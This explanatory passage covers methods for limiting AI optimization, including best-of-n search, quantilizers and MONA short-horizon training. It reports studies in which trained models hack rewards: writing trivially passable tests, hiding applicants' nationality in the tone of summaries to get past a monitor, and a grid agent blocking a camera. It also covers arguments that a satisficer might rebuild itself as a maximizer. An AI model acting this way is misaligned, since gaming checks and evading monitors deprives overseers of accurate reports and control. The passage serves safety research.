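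*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a neural network used camera images and written instructions to propose up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence. The researchers then added errors to the simulator's predictions, such as wrong object positions or an arm that responded too strongly.

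Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of proposals from 1 to 75 raised the share of runs that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with flawed simulators and to 49.8% with an accurate one. The share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed simulators and to 4.5% with the accurate one. More search therefore helped on average, but simulator errors removed much of the benefit.

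In some groups of tasks, more search made results worse. In one group involving simulated human hands, increasing the number of proposals from 30 to 75 cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers chose this group because it showed the effect strongly, and it had only 50 runs at each setting.

A stricter rule accepted only movements the simulator predicted to be safe. On one set of recorded decisions, it still picked an unsafe movement 95 times when choosing from 5 proposals and 161 times when choosing from 75. A safety check that relies on the same predictions cannot catch these cases.

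The best-of-n bound offers little protection here because the robot can make up to 40 decisions in a run. Best-of-75 could therefore make a harmful combination of movements up to 75⁴⁰ (about 10⁷⁵) times as likely.

A softer version of best-of-n draws a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score), so a smaller β makes the probabilities more equal. With 75 proposals and a simulated arm that responded too strongly, a moderate β raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. A very small β lost most of the benefit of selection. The gain was smaller when the simulator had object positions wrong, and no single β worked best for every kind of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of language-model answers where the reward model is uncertain.

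### Could a cautious system build a maximizer?

An older way to limit a search is satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. In a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argues that satisficing doesn't make an AI safe if the AI can modify itself. Turning itself into a maximizer may be an easy way for the AI to reach its target, and nothing in the target rules that out.

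A commenter gave an example of a satisficer, Sally, who can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer before a coin toss. She needs an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. The toss gives her either 8 paperclips or the chance to choose a prize, and she will be offered 9 before she is offered 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5. As a maximizer, she would wait for the 10, which raises her expected prize to 9.

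Another commenter objected that the result depends on how the designer defines "good enough". If Sally's goal gives no extra value to paperclips beyond the ninth, she gains nothing by holding out for ten. Armstrong replied that such an agent is still a maximizer, but its goal has an upper limit. It may still do dangerous things to become more certain of reaching the target, such as counting its paperclips obsessively.

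MIRI argues that quantilizers can avoid this problem, because building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If the people whose actions make up the trusted distribution would hand a task to a dangerous maximizer once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten million. This argument is weaker for jobs in which people routinely build optimizing software, because building optimizers would then be common in the trusted distribution.

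Randomness alone does not provide a quantilizer's protection. The results on power-seeking in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cover quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes. A uniform distribution contains no information about which outcomes people consider normal, so a designer has no reason to trust it.

### What a weaker search gives up

A quantilizer can raise the probability of an action by at most a fixed factor, whether the action is useful or harmful. If scientists following their usual methods would find a certain cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in ten million attempts. It would never find the cure if the scientists would never try the right experiment.

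To have at least an even chance of getting a useful action that has probability g under the trusted distribution, a designer needs q to be at most 2g. If a disaster has probability h under the same distribution, the bound on its risk is then at least h/(2g). Keeping that bound below one in 1,000 requires the disaster to be at least 500 times rarer than the useful action. Disasters may be that rare in routine work, but this is harder to establish for unusual plans, where a quantilizer could offer the most improvement over people.

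*Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A designer may see better results long before any harm. If the original risk is one in a million, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the bound from one in 10,000 to one in 100, but 50 trial runs would probably go well.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that satisficers and quantilizers would lose too much performance to be worth using, because they restrict all of an agent's planning equally. The document does not measure this loss, and it notes that most methods for limiting optimization remain untested in frontier AI systems. The exception it names is a method that restricts how far ahead the training process looks.

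### Short-horizon training with approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to more reward later. It can therefore teach an agent to prepare an exploit in one step and use it in a later one. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) removes this incentive by training each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. An agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer.

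*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared this method, also called MONA, with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests measured whether they were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

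In a second task, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

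The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. This model earned more reward than was possible without using nationality, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The model trained with MONA earned roughly the highest reward possible without nationality, and the same change did not affect it.

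The third task compared agents trained with different horizons. An agent on a grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The point for the second box could offset up to 100 extra steps, so an agent that looked far enough ahead had a reason to block the camera. Agents trained with a horizon of one step did not learn to do this, but the behavior became more likely as the horizon grew. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

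The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this now raised its approval score.

MONA does not prevent single-step exploits. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also mislead the overseer about how useful an action is. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. They also note that MONA removes the incentive for longer exploits but does not guarantee that an agent never carries one out, since it might have learned to do so elsewhere.

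Like a quantilizer, MONA may exclude good strategies along with bad ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they would first improve monitoring. They see MONA as an option for much more capable systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.
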